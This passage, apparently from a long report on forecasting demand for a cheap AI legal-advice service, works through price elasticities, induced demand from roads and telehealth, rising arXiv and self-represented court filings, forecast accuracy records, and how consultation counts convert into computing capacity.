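- Luna: ln(13.8) / ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 1.1

Both are above one, so total spending rose, to about 2.2 times its previous level for Terra and 1.4 times for Luna. But there are several reasons not to use these figures to predict how the whole market would respond.

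The models were only 18 days old when the discounts began, and developers were still trying them out, so use would probably have grown at the original prices too. The baseline also includes the day before their release. OpenRouter uses Sol as a comparison because it was released on the same day and kept its price. Sol's use rose by only 11%, and allowing for that growth changes the elasticities only slightly, to 1.8 and 1.1. But some customers may have left Sol for the discounted models, in which case Sol's growth understates how much Terra and Luna would have grown without the discounts.

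OpenRouter also reports that the two models' share of all tokens on the site rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models' share by 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that most of the gain came from other companies. But shares add up to 100%, so when one model's share rises, the others' combined share must fall, even if nobody switches. Suppose customers buy 1,000 tokens, 7 of them from Luna and Terra, and the discounts lead them to buy 77 more from these two models without buying fewer from anyone else. Luna and Terra then have 84 of 1,077 tokens, or 7.8%, and everyone else's share has fallen from 99.3% to 92.2%.

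Token counts are better evidence of whether use was new. Use of other companies' models rose slightly during the discounts, although use of Anthropic's fell. This suggests that some of the Luna and Terra use was additional, but use of those other models might have risen faster without the discounts. Some customers may also have moved from OpenAI's own service to OpenRouter for its half-price offer, which applied only there. Their use would be new to OpenRouter but not to the market.

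When the promotion ended, prices stayed below their July level because OpenAI's own list-price cuts remained in force. Luna still cost 80% less than at launch and Terra 20% less, but both now cost twice as much as during the promotion. Over the next six days, average daily use of the two models was 1.38 times as high as during the discounts. The formula gives an elasticity of about −0.5, which would mean that higher prices increase use. OpenRouter said in a post on X that the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. If a few customers can raise total use while the price doubles, they may also have caused some of the rise during the discounts.

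About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discounts used either model again in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Six days is short, so some occasional users probably came back later. But OpenRouter left out accounts it classed as "churned", which may make retention look better than it was. Sol also went on sale at half price on 17 August, which could have drawn some customers away.

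### A test at an intermediate price

In the legal-advice example, a forecaster could not rely on any of these AI estimates, because they show how software developers choose between models, not how tenants decide whether to ask for advice. Past changes in lawyers' fees would be more relevant, but they can't show which curve is right at $3.

A small trial at $30 could help narrow the choice of demand curve. Suppose the forecaster offers 2,000 adults consultations with a human lawyer for $30 each over eight weeks and pays the rest of the $300 fee. At the usual price, they would buy about 31 consultations in that time. At $30 they would buy about 58 if the straight line is right, 76 on the exponential curve and 308 on the constant-elasticity curve. Even if some people used the trial for old problems, the forecaster could probably tell 308 consultations from 58 or 76.

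In a trial at $30, the subsidy would cost at most about $83,000 if one of the three curves is right. A trial at $3 would measure demand at that price directly, but on the constant-elasticity curve the same people would ask for about 3,100 consultations, and the subsidy would cost more than $900,000. After a $30 trial, the forecaster would still have to extrapolate to $3, but over a tenfold fall in price instead of a hundredfold one.

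## Measuring use that appears only when a service gets cheaper

A trial at $30 could show how many consultations people want, but it would be too small to show how many of them replaced a visit to a lawyer. To separate new use from use that moved from another service, researchers look for a place where a service suddenly became cheaper or easier to get, and compare it with a similar place where it did not. This comparison is possible only after the change, so a forecaster has to rely on results from older services.

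Suppose the AI legal service opens in one region of 1 million adults but not in a neighbouring region of the same size. Over the next year, lawyers' consultations fall from 100,000 to 45,000 in the first region and from 100,000 to 95,000 in the second. The first region would probably have lost 5,000 consultations anyway, so the service replaced about 50,000. If it gave 400,000 consultations that year, the other 350,000, or 87.5%, were new. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two regions would have changed in the same way without the service. If a recession hit only the first region and people there stopped paying for lawyers, the analyst would wrongly count those lost consultations as replaced by the service.

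Rearranging the same numbers gives a formula for total use:

total use = replaced use / (1 − new share)

In the example, 50,000 / 0.125 = 400,000. A forecaster can calculate total use from an estimate of how many existing consultations will move to the new service and the share of use that was new in a comparable market.

### Roads

A new road lane saves drivers time, so it acts like a price cut. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how much extra driving new lanes cause, using data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas. Between 1983 and 2003, driving on these highways doubled, while their lane-kilometres grew by only 12%. Those two figures give an elasticity of about 6.2, which is far too high because population and car use were growing whether or not anyone built roads.

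Comparing cities removes the growth they all shared, but planners do not build roads at random. If they build where they expect traffic, cities with more roads will have more driving even if the roads caused none of it. They may also build roads to help declining cities, which would make the effect of roads on driving look smaller than it is.

Duranton and Turner addressed this with three old maps: the 1947 plan for the interstate system, the railway network of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. All three help predict how many interstates a city has today, partly because engineers turned abandoned railways into roads. But railway companies in the 1890s could not have known how much people would want to drive in 1983. So after adjusting for population and geography, Duranton and Turner could treat the differences in roads that the maps predict as unrelated to demand.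 Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity of driving to road length |
|---|---|
| Cities with more and fewer lanes | 0.86 |
| Changes within each city over ten years | 1.00 |
| Differences in lanes that the old maps predict | 1.03 |

The last estimate has a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.25. Used alone, the 1947 plan gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75, though the expeditions predict modern roads less well. Because the three methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the elasticity is close to one, though they could all be wrong. Earlier studies of American counties, cities and states had mostly found 0.3 to 0.7. Hsu and Zhang (2014) later found an elasticity of about one in Japanese urban areas.

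At an elasticity of one, driving grows in proportion to the lanes, so each lane ends up as full as before. The new lanes shorten journeys at first, but then more people drive and journey times climb back. A forecaster cannot use the 1.03 as a price elasticity, because journey times hardly change in the long run. By the same reasoning, moving some drivers onto buses should not reduce traffic, because other drivers will take their place. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that a city's supply of buses affected how much people drove.

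They also estimated where the extra driving came from:

| Source of the extra driving on interstates | Share |
|---|---|
| Trucks | 19% to 29% |
| Households driving more | 9% to 39% |
| People moving to the city | 5% to 21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0% to 10% |

The household range is wide because the travel surveys did not record which roads people used. The figure is 9% if their extra driving was spread over all roads and 39% if it was all on interstates. The high ends of the four ranges add up to 99%, but the low ends add up to 33%, so the list of sources could be incomplete.

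Only the last row is substitution for the city, which suggests a new share of at least 90%. The share is lower for the whole country, because people who move to a city with better roads would have driven somewhere else, and some of the extra trucks probably used to take routes through other cities. The new share therefore depends on the area the analyst considers, as it does for a legal service that attracts clients from the next region.

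### Telehealth

Estimates of the new share for telehealth, meaning appointments with a doctor by phone or video, range from almost nothing to nearly 90%.

In *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) studied services that let patients contact a doctor directly about acute respiratory illnesses, such as coughs and sinus infections. They used claims from 2011 to 2013 for over 300,000 commercially insured patients. They estimated that 12% of the virtual visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user. At those shares, 100 virtual visits replace only 12 ordinary ones, so telehealth cuts an insurer's spending only if a virtual visit costs less than 12% of the visit it replaces.

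Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, found that most extra telehealth visits replaced visits in person. They studied 5.5 million patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and compared hospital-and-clinic groups that used telehealth heavily in 2020 with groups that used it little. From 2019 to 2021–22, patients of the heavy users gained 1.26 more telehealth visits a year than patients of the light users, but only 0.21 more visits of all kinds, so about 17% of the extra telehealth visits were new. Relative to patients of the light users, their total visits rose by 2.2% and spending by 1.6%.

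The 17% is sensitive to small errors because it comes from a small change in a large total, roughly 9.5 visits per patient a year. If the estimate of that total were off by 1%, the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 24%. The two sets of patients also differed by region. About 51% of patients in the heavy-use groups lived in the Northeast, against 2% in the light-use groups, and the pandemic hit regions at different times. Of the $248 rise in annual spending per patient, $172 went to hospital admissions, which are hard to attribute to video calls.

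A study led by the University of California, Los Angeles found no clear change in total visits or spending with greater telehealth use. Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, compared regions with high and low telehealth use, using records of 3.04 million insured adults. In 2020, telehealth made up 40.7% of visits in the high-use regions and 2.5% in the low-use ones. By 2021–2023, total visits had fallen by 2.4% in the high-use regions relative to the low-use ones, with a margin of error from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise. Spending was 0.5% lower, with a margin of error from 13.1% lower to 13.9% higher.

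These margins are narrow enough to rule out a new share like Ashwood and colleagues' 88% for telehealth as a whole. About 10% of all visits in the study were by telehealth. If the share in 2021–2023 was 10% in the high-use regions and zero in the low-use ones, a new share of 88% would have raised total visits by 9.6%, well above the 3.6% limit. A new share of 17% would have raised them by only 1.7%, which the study could not have told apart from zero. Under the same assumption, the highest new share that fits the data is about 35%.

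### Why the telehealth results differ

The telehealth studies differ in who supplied the visits. In the 2017 study, patients could use a separate service whose doctors added to the supply of appointments. In the Medicare study, most telehealth visits were probably with the patient's usual doctors, who have limited hours. Video calls take up time those doctors could spend seeing patients in person, so total visits can rise only if appointments get shorter or doctors work more. The results fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. The Stockholm study *Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption*, which also looked at direct-to-consumer services, found that their users later increased their use of health care more than matched patients who had seen a doctor in person.

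Most of that increase came within a month, so some of it may have been follow-up appointments for the same problem. A forecaster who counts every extra visit as a new need met would overstate the benefit, although each visit still takes a doctor's time.

The type of illness probably matters too. Most coughs get better on their own, so the usual alternative to a virtual visit is no visit. The Medicare patients averaged more than six chronic conditions and would have seen a doctor anyway. Nakamoto and colleagues also included only people who had visited a primary care doctor in 2019, which leaves out people who never go, the most likely source of new demand. In the legal-advice example, most of the demand would have to come from people like them.

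The type of insurance seems a weaker explanation. Mafi and colleagues found no clear change in visits among patients with commercial insurance, Medicare or Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes). Commercially insured patients, who are most similar to those in the 2017 study, had about 4% fewer visits in high-use regions, with a margin of error from 13% fewer to 6% more.

Mafi thinks telehealth so far looks more like a substitute for in-person care than an expansion of it, according to UCLA Health's *Telemedicine has not led to increased use of medical care*. That seems right for the American health system up to 2023. The 88% figure is a better guide for a separate, optional service with plenty of capacity, which is closer to the AI legal adviser. But that figure comes from insured Americans with respiratory illness more than a decade ago, and virtual visits were nowhere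 near a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones.

### Papers on arXiv

AI tools have reduced the effort needed for some kinds of work, including writing scientific papers. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and roughly doubled again over the next two.

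AI became available to researchers almost everywhere at once, so there is no arXiv without AI to compare with, but an analyst can use the earlier trend. From 2016 to 2024, September submissions grew by about 9.6% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026, so about 15,700 submissions, or 39% of the actual total, are above the trend. This may understate the effect of AI because some researchers were already using chatbots by 2024, or overstate it because other things could have changed after 2024.

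The 39% can't all be counted as new research, because some of the extra papers may report work that would otherwise have gone to a journal without appearing on arXiv, and some authors may be splitting one study into several papers. Boboris reports that open repositories are seeing more submissions per author, which could mean faster research or less work in each paper. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would have to follow the same authors over time and compare their arXiv papers with their papers elsewhere.

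On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that month, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. The cap does not affect the many authors who submit one paper a month, and some prolific authors may have asked co-authors to submit for them. From October, the count excludes papers that authors would have submitted without the cap, so a curve fitted to it will underestimate demand.

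### Lawsuits without lawyers

People in the United States can sue in federal court without a lawyer, and chatbots have made it easier to write the documents. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding those filed by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party had long been about 11%, but it reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

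*Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that people representing themselves filed an average of about 23,000 lawsuits a year from 2005 to 2022. The number then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2025 total was about 18,500 above the earlier average, and that excess was 45% of the year's self-represented lawsuits.

Some of those 18,500 people might have hired a lawyer if they had not had AI. If that explained most of the increase, lawsuits filed by lawyers should have fallen, but they rose too. Self-represented plaintiffs account for 59% of the growth in civil lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Plaintiffs with lawyers account for the other 41%. This suggests that most of the extra self-represented lawsuits were new to the federal courts, although lawyers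 might have filed even more without AI. Some of the lawsuits may also have moved from state courts, which these records do not cover.

It is less certain that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy found that it was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, and absent from more complex ones. The complex cases are a rough comparison group, because a chatbot helps less with them. But anything else that increased simple disputes, such as a rise in consumer debt, would produce the same pattern. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's paper cannot prove its conclusion about AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise, from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after, which remained after adjusting for earlier trends. This makes a statistical fluke unlikely,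 but does not show who used AI.

### When a scarce step follows the cheap one

AI can make it much cheaper to write a paper or a complaint, but arXiv's volunteer moderators still have to check the paper and a judge still has to rule on the complaint. arXiv's September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to 404 Media's *People using AI to represent themselves in court are clogging the system*, Shah and Levy report that the self-represented cases are also "heavier", with more motions for judges to deal with.

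A scarce second step, like the user's time, limits how far the full cost can fall. American federal courts charge $405 to file a lawsuit. Suppose a tenant in the legal-advice example needs a consultation and then must pay a similar fee to sue. The cost falls from $705 with a lawyer's advice to $408 with the AI's, a 42% cut rather than a 99% one. A new share measured among people who only wanted a question answered would therefore be too high for people who have to go to court.

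Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, applies similar reasoning to companies that use AI to check their own work. A firm that now checks a tenth of its transactions might check all of them if each check became very cheap. But it would still have to assemble the evidence and handle the cases the AI flagged, and if those tasks make up most of the total cost, cheaper checks will not lead to many more of them. Hill presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

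Small studies can also miss the queue at the second step. Suppose 2,000 adults try the legal service for a year and make 700 new consultations, and one in a hundred leads to a lawsuit. The courts receive seven extra cases and handle them at the usual speed. At the same rate, 37 million new consultations across the country would produce 370,000 lawsuits. American federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. With that many extra lawsuits, cases would take much longer, and some people would stop seeking advice they could not act on. Even a launch across a whole region might not reveal this in the first year, because backlogs take time to build.

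Long queues and poor results do not always reduce use, however. Self-represented plaintiffs are filing more lawsuits than ever, although they lost 96% of their cases between 1998 and 2017 and, as Levy told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, still very rarely win. Some may not know the odds, or may hope for a settlement. A roughly correct forecast of the number of consultations can therefore be good enough to estimate computing use but lead to badly wrong estimates of the benefits.

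Whoever runs the scarce step may also ration it. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. The cap also counts rejected papers towards an author's limit. If courts responded to a surge in lawsuits by raising their fees or limiting how often one person can sue, measurements of demand from before the change would no longer apply.

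### Applying this to legal advice

Suppose the AI service replaces 5 million of the 10 million consultations that lawyers now give each year. The total then depends on the new share:

| New share | Where it might come from | AI consultations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Telehealth in Medicare | 6 million |
| 50% | Assumed for comparison | 10 million |
| 88% | Direct-to-consumer telehealth | 42 million |
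| 94% | Assumed for comparison | 83 million |

The formula is very sensitive to errors in the new share when that share is high. Raising the share from 17% to 50% adds 4 million consultations, while raising it from 88% to 94% adds 41 million. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters in a study that finds mostly substitution, but it can double the forecast in one that finds mostly new use. When most use is new, it is safer to estimate the number of new consultations directly.

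The 5 million is also a guess. If the service replaced all 10 million consultations and the new share were still 88%, the total would be 83 million. The number of consultations replaced and the new share may also depend on each other. If people trust the AI more, it will replace more lawyers and also attract more new users, so the forecaster should not change one number while holding the other fixed. Launching in one region would let the forecaster measure both together.

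A hundredfold price cut should bring in more new use than the price cuts behind the telehealth figures, so 88% could be too low. It could also be too high, because Ashwood and colleagues studied people who had insurance to help pay and an illness they could recognise, whereas people often do not see their problems as legal.

The formula can also test a forecast made by another method. If someone predicts 100 million consultations, at most 10 million can be replacements, so the new share has to be at least 90%. Telehealth reached 88% only for a separate service that treated minor illnesses, so the forecaster should be able to explain why the share would be even higher for legal advice.

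## Comparing track records and combining estimates

The five methods put demand for the legal service anywhere from 10 million to 1 billion consultations a year. An analyst can narrow that range by relying on the methods that have predicted best in the past. To compare the methods fairly, the analyst needs forecasts written down before the outcome was known and has to score all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

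Famous forecasts are poor evidence of how accurate a method is. People still cite McKinsey's mobile phone forecast because it was wrong by a factor of more than 100, and a 15% error would have been forgotten. Successes can mislead too, since forecasters are more likely to publish the forecasts that came true. Few of the tests in earlier sections recorded their forecasts in advance and also covered many cases. McFadden's team wrote down its BART forecast in advance, but that forecast covers only one railway. The electronics test covered 21 products, but the researchers already knew how large each market had become.

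### New products

Kenneth Kahn, who studies how companies forecast new products, asked managers how accurate their forecasts had been a year after launch. The average answer was 58%, and *New Product Forecasting Benchmarks* breaks it down by type of product:

| Type of new product | Average accuracy reported |
|---|---|
| Cheaper version of an existing product | 72% |
| Improved product | 65% |
| Addition to a product line | 63% |
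| Existing product in a new market | 54% |
| Product in a category new to the company | 47% |
| Product new to the world | 40% |

These are managers' own reports, and managers may remember their better forecasts more easily. Products cancelled before launch also had no sales to compare with their forecasts. An accuracy of 40% does not show whether sales were higher or lower than forecast, and an average can hide a few very large errors. The ranking is easier to believe than the percentages, because forecasters have less evidence when a product is new to everyone. The AI legal adviser is close to the bottom of the table.

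Reported results are much better for commercial tests of ordinary goods. Mas-Machuca and colleagues cite 1,370 validation studies and an accuracy within 9% for BASES, a widely used test that the research company Nielsen runs before a launch. But BASES can draw on a database of 60,000 earlier products, and Mas-Machuca and colleagues warn that tests of a product idea are inaccurate for breakthrough products.

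Forecasts improve quickly once a service has a few customers. Wright and Stern, in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, predicted how many people would try a product in its first year from the number who tried it in the first 13 weeks. They used earlier launches to work out what share of first-year users had usually started by then. If that share was 40% and 2 million people tried the new product in those weeks, the forecast would be 5 million. They tested the method on 34 launches of new drugs that family doctors could prescribe, none of which they had used to develop it. Its average error was 43% smaller than that of the best statistical model they compared it with. The method can't be used before launch, but anyone planning for the legal service's fifth year could replace most of the guesswork within months of its opening.

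### Traffic on new roads and railways

Planners usually have to forecast traffic before a government will pay for a road or railway, so transport has one of the better records for checking forecasts against outcomes. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compares first-year traffic on 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998, with the forecasts that decision makers had when they approved them.

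| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects more than 20% off | 84%, all too high | 50%, in both directions |
| Projects more than 40% off | 72%, all too high | 25%, in both directions |

The rail column leaves out two German projects that did unusually well. With them included, average traffic was still 40% below forecast. In Bangkok, planners forecast 2.5 times as many passengers as the Skytrain attracted, and the operator ended up with carriages it did not need and platforms too long for its trains.

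Road forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and old data caused some of the errors. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish traffic fell for the first time in decades, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the change were permanent. Traffic grew again in the 1980s, and the average error in Danish forecasts rose from 3% to 55%.

A later, larger review, *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (US National Academies, 2020), covered about 1,300 road projects and found traffic 6% below forecast on average. The typical error was 17%, and 90% of projects had traffic between 38% below and 37% above forecast. Forecasts had become more accurate over time, whereas Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found no improvement. But the newer data include more routine work, such as repaving, where planners already know how many cars use the road. The sample is also limited to projects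 whose agencies had kept their old forecasts.

Some of the error came from the economy. For each percentage point that unemployment rose by the opening year, typical traffic was 3% lower. But perfect economic predictions would not have made every traffic forecast accurate. A bridge in Florida carried 60% less traffic than planners had forecast. After the researchers corrected the forecast using actual employment, population and fuel prices, traffic was still 56% below it.

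Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compiled data on 2,062 public projects of eight kinds. On average, use was 34% below forecast for rail and 58% below for rapid bus lines, but close to forecast for roads, bridges and power plants. They had data on use for only some of the projects, so the averages for several kinds come from small samples.

### Why forecasts run high

Some forecasters want to show high demand. Kahn, in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting*, writes that product managers tend to raise their forecasts to get a product approved. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked project managers why traffic had differed from the forecast, and also collected researchers' explanations. Deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common explanation for rail but not a main one for roads, perhaps because rail projects usually compete harder for money. It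 is hard to know how far to trust these explanations, since managers might prefer to blame a forecaster.

Other forecasters sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts. *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* found that overconfident managers were more likely to forecast too many sales. They also charged higher prices, which reduced actual sales.

Forecasts can look too high even when nobody was biased, because organisations mostly build the projects with the best forecasts. Suppose a company considers ten services, each of which would attract 100 million uses a year. Its analysts forecast 50 million for five of them and 150 million for the other five, so the errors cancel out. If the company launches only the five with high forecasts, each will fall a third short of its forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this happens whenever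 forecasts influence which projects go ahead, and that a stricter cut-off makes the shortfall larger. They do not deny that some planners deceive, but argue that a shortfall among completed projects cannot prove it. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that such selection may affect their own data.

Selection can also bias AI forecasts. An analyst who estimates demand for 50 possible services and then studies the ten with the highest estimates will tend to pick the ones with the largest overestimates. Cutting all 50 estimates by the same percentage would give a better total but leave the same ten at the top. The analyst could instead re-estimate demand for those ten from fresh data, which would not share the errors that put them on the list.

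### The five methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | How often researchers have checked it | Usual direction of error | When to trust it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | What people say they would do | Hundreds of times for prices, far less often for uptake | Too high, though sometimes too low for time savings | The question spells out price, effort and deadline |
| Human stand-in | How much people use a service once they have it | Rarely, and against somewhat different products | Unclear: novelty and backlog raise use, awkwardness lowers it | The trial is long, charges the real price and recruits at random |
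| Comparable markets | Use of similar services, and how fast they spread | A few times, mostly for consumer goods | Too low if the old market sets the size, often too high if managers do | Several markets, chosen by a rule |
| Price extrapolation | How use responds to price changes so far | Often near existing prices, rarely far below them | Depends on the curve | The new price is close to prices people have already paid |
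| Induced use | How much use was new after an earlier change | Often for roads, seldom elsewhere, and hardly ever as a forecast | Unclear | The supplier and users resemble those in the earlier case |

Few of the cases behind this table involved prices falling nearly a hundredfold. OpenRouter's largest discount was tenfold and lasted about two weeks. Some households in Kenya got a free electricity connection, but people buy a connection only once. The price of a given level of AI capability would fall a hundredfold in under four years at its recent rate of decline, but better models also explain part of the growth in AI use.

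Most of the recorded errors are overestimates, as with railways and microcredit, but in those cases the new service was not dramatically cheaper than what people already had. The best-known underestimates, for Uber and mobile phones, involved services that became much cheaper or easier to use and found customers outside the old market. These cases are famous, so they cannot show how common such underestimates are. The records are therefore a better guide to the possible size of the error in the legal forecast than to its direction. When the user's time is included, the full cost of a consultation falls only about 24-fold, which is closer to the tested cases but still well outside most of them.

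### Averaging the estimates

A forecaster who cannot tell which of the five methods is best can average their estimates. Because the ranges are so wide, the forecaster should average on a log scale, which treats estimates of half and double the actual demand as equally large errors. The midpoint of a range is then the square root of the product of its low and high ends.

| Method | Range (million consultations a year) | Midpoint on a log scale |
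|---|---|---|
| Survey | 66 to 139 | 96 |
| Human stand-in | 98 to 195 | 138 |
| Comparable markets | 60 to 200 | 110 |
| Price extrapolation | 20 to 1,000 | 141 |
| Induced use | 10 to 42 | 20 |

The geometric mean of the five midpoints (the fifth root of their product) is about 84 million. Ordinary averages would have given 183 million, mainly because the ordinary midpoint of the range from price extrapolation is 510 million.

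There is a lot of evidence that averaging forecasts helps, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of it. In a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, a simple average of several methods beat the individual methods. In a much later contest, a simple average came third for yearly data against far more elaborate entries. Giving more weight to the forecasts that did best in the past seems an obvious improvement, but equal weights are hard to beat, partly because estimating the weights adds error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights have to be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully.

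Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose actual demand for the legal service is 100 million. The five midpoints would be off by a factor of 1.6 on average, and the combined estimate by a factor of only 1.2. But if demand is 300 million, all five midpoints are too low, and the combined estimate is off by a factor of 3.6, the same as their average error.

Forecasts that share information tend to miss in the same direction, as Wang and colleagues warn. Several of the legal estimates assume that the service will be well established by its fifth year. Earlier sections also gave more cautious versions of three of them:

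- the survey, if users consult the service twice a year instead of four times: 33 million to 70 million
- the stand-in, if only 40% of adults know about the service: 39 million to 78 million
- comparable markets, if the service spreads at the average speed in the Bass model: 16 million to 55 million

With these three ranges, the combined estimate falls from 84 million to 47 million. Averaging cannot correct for an assumption that most of the methods share, so the forecaster has to examine it directly.

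### What equal weights hide

Equal weights give the induced-use estimate as much influence as any other, although it depends on a guess that the service will replace 5 million consultations with lawyers. Without the induced-use estimate, the combined estimate would be 120 million. If the service replaced all 10 million consultations, the induced-use range would be 20 million to 83 million and the combined estimate would be 96 million.

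They also ignore the width of each range, which is 50-fold for price and only twofold for the stand-in. The textbook solution is to weight each forecast by one over the square of its typical error. Using each range's width on the log scale as that error would give a combined estimate of nearly 100 million. But a range may be narrow only because the forecaster left things out, and weighting by width would then count it too heavily. The stand-in range allows for backlog but not for chance variation in a sample of 200 people, or for adults who never hear of the service.

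These choices raise the estimate from 84 million to at most about 120 million, a factor of 1.4. Assuming that the service would be less established lowered it to 47 million, a factor of 1.8. The forecaster should therefore spend at least as much effort on judging how established the service will be as on choosing the weights.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend a different correction, reference class forecasting, which adjusts a forecast using the errors in similar past forecasts. They illustrate it with an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar projects, an expert on the team recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued and took eight years.

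The adjusted estimate for the legal service depends on which past forecasts are used to correct it. The railway record, where traffic averaged 51% below forecast, would lower the estimate from 84 million to 41 million, while the road record would raise it to 92 million. Neither is a close match for the legal service, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that comparable cases are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. The rail correction would also correct for some optimism twice, because the survey estimate already includes a discount for people who say they will buy and do not.

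A range of 28 million to 252 million, a factor of three on either side of 84 million, seems reasonable given the errors in the transport record and the low accuracy managers report for products new to the world. The factor of three is a judgement, and a forecaster who doubts that the service will be well known by year five should shift the whole range down.

### A ceiling on people's time

The high end of the price range, 1,000 million consultations, would take up 500 million hours, or five hours a year for every adult, including those with no legal problem. Suppose the forecaster thinks adults will spend at most two hours a year each, on average. The ceiling is then

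100 million adults × 2 hours ÷ 0.5 hours per consultation = 400 million consultations

The ceiling of 400 million consultations already allows almost three for each of the 140 million legal problems that the country's adults have each year. It cuts the range from price extrapolation to between 20 million and 400 million and lowers the combined estimate from 84 million to 77 million. The other four ranges are all below the ceiling, so they do not change.

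The two-hour figure is a guess, but the forecaster could check it against the time people spend on similar chores, such as tax returns. The earlier curve that counted the user's time as part of the price had no separate ceiling, yet it reached only 240 million consultations at $3, or a little over an hour per adult.

The ceiling disappears if the customers are software agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person at each step. A landlord's agent could ask the legal service about every lease, late payment and letter to a tenant, and nobody would spend half an hour on each question. If a million businesses had agents that each asked four questions every working day, they would ask about 1,000 million a year. Each business would pay $3,000 a year, which many would find cheap compared with a lawyer. Budgets and the time staff need to act on the answers would then limit use.

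The survey, the stand-in trial, the advice lines and the telehealth studies all measured use by people, so they could not detect demand from software. The forecaster should estimate that demand separately and add it to the figure for people. Averaging the two would understate total use, because a question from a landlord's software does not replace one from a tenant.

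## From demand to computing capacity

Whoever runs the legal service has to order chips and electricity well before knowing how many people will use it. A demand forecast becomes a computing forecast by multiplying four numbers:

users × uses per user × tokens per use × computing per token

The combined estimate for the service's fifth year is 84 million consultations, or three each for 28 million adults. At 50,000 tokens per consultation, the service would process 4.2 trillion tokens that year, which is very little by the standards of 2026. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 483 trillion tokens in September and puts its share of the world's token use at about 2%. At that rate, OpenRouter processes as many tokens in about six hours as the service would in the whole year.

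The figure of 50,000 tokens per consultation is a guess with some basis in OpenRouter's records. Between June and October 2026, requests to AI agents averaged 48,282 tokens, coding requests 61,007 and all other requests 9,477. A consultation could therefore use about 50,000 tokens as one agent request, in which the model reads the lease and looks up the law, or as five ordinary exchanges. Two ordinary exchanges would take about 20,000 tokens, and four agent requests about 200,000.

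At the lowest figures, 10 million consultations a year of 20,000 tokens each, the service needs 0.2 trillion tokens a year. With 1,000 million consultations of 200,000 tokens each, it needs 200 trillion, 1,000 times as many. The number of consultations accounts for a factor of 100 and the tokens per consultation for a factor of 10.

Capacity also has to cover the busiest hours. The 4.2 trillion tokens average about 133,000 a second, but more people will ask about an eviction at 7 p.m. than at 4 a.m. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) that the servers answering AI requests will run at an average of 20% of their maximum in 2030. At that level, the supplier needs enough capacity for five times the average rate.

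### How errors multiply

If tokens per use turn out to be double the forecast, so does total computing, and the same is true of the other three factors. The combined error depends on whether the separate errors point the same way. Suppose each factor could easily be off by a factor of two. If the forecaster has set all four too low, the forecast is too low by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. The typical combined error is then

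ln(combined error) = √[ln(error 1)² + ln(error 2)² + … + ln(error n)²]

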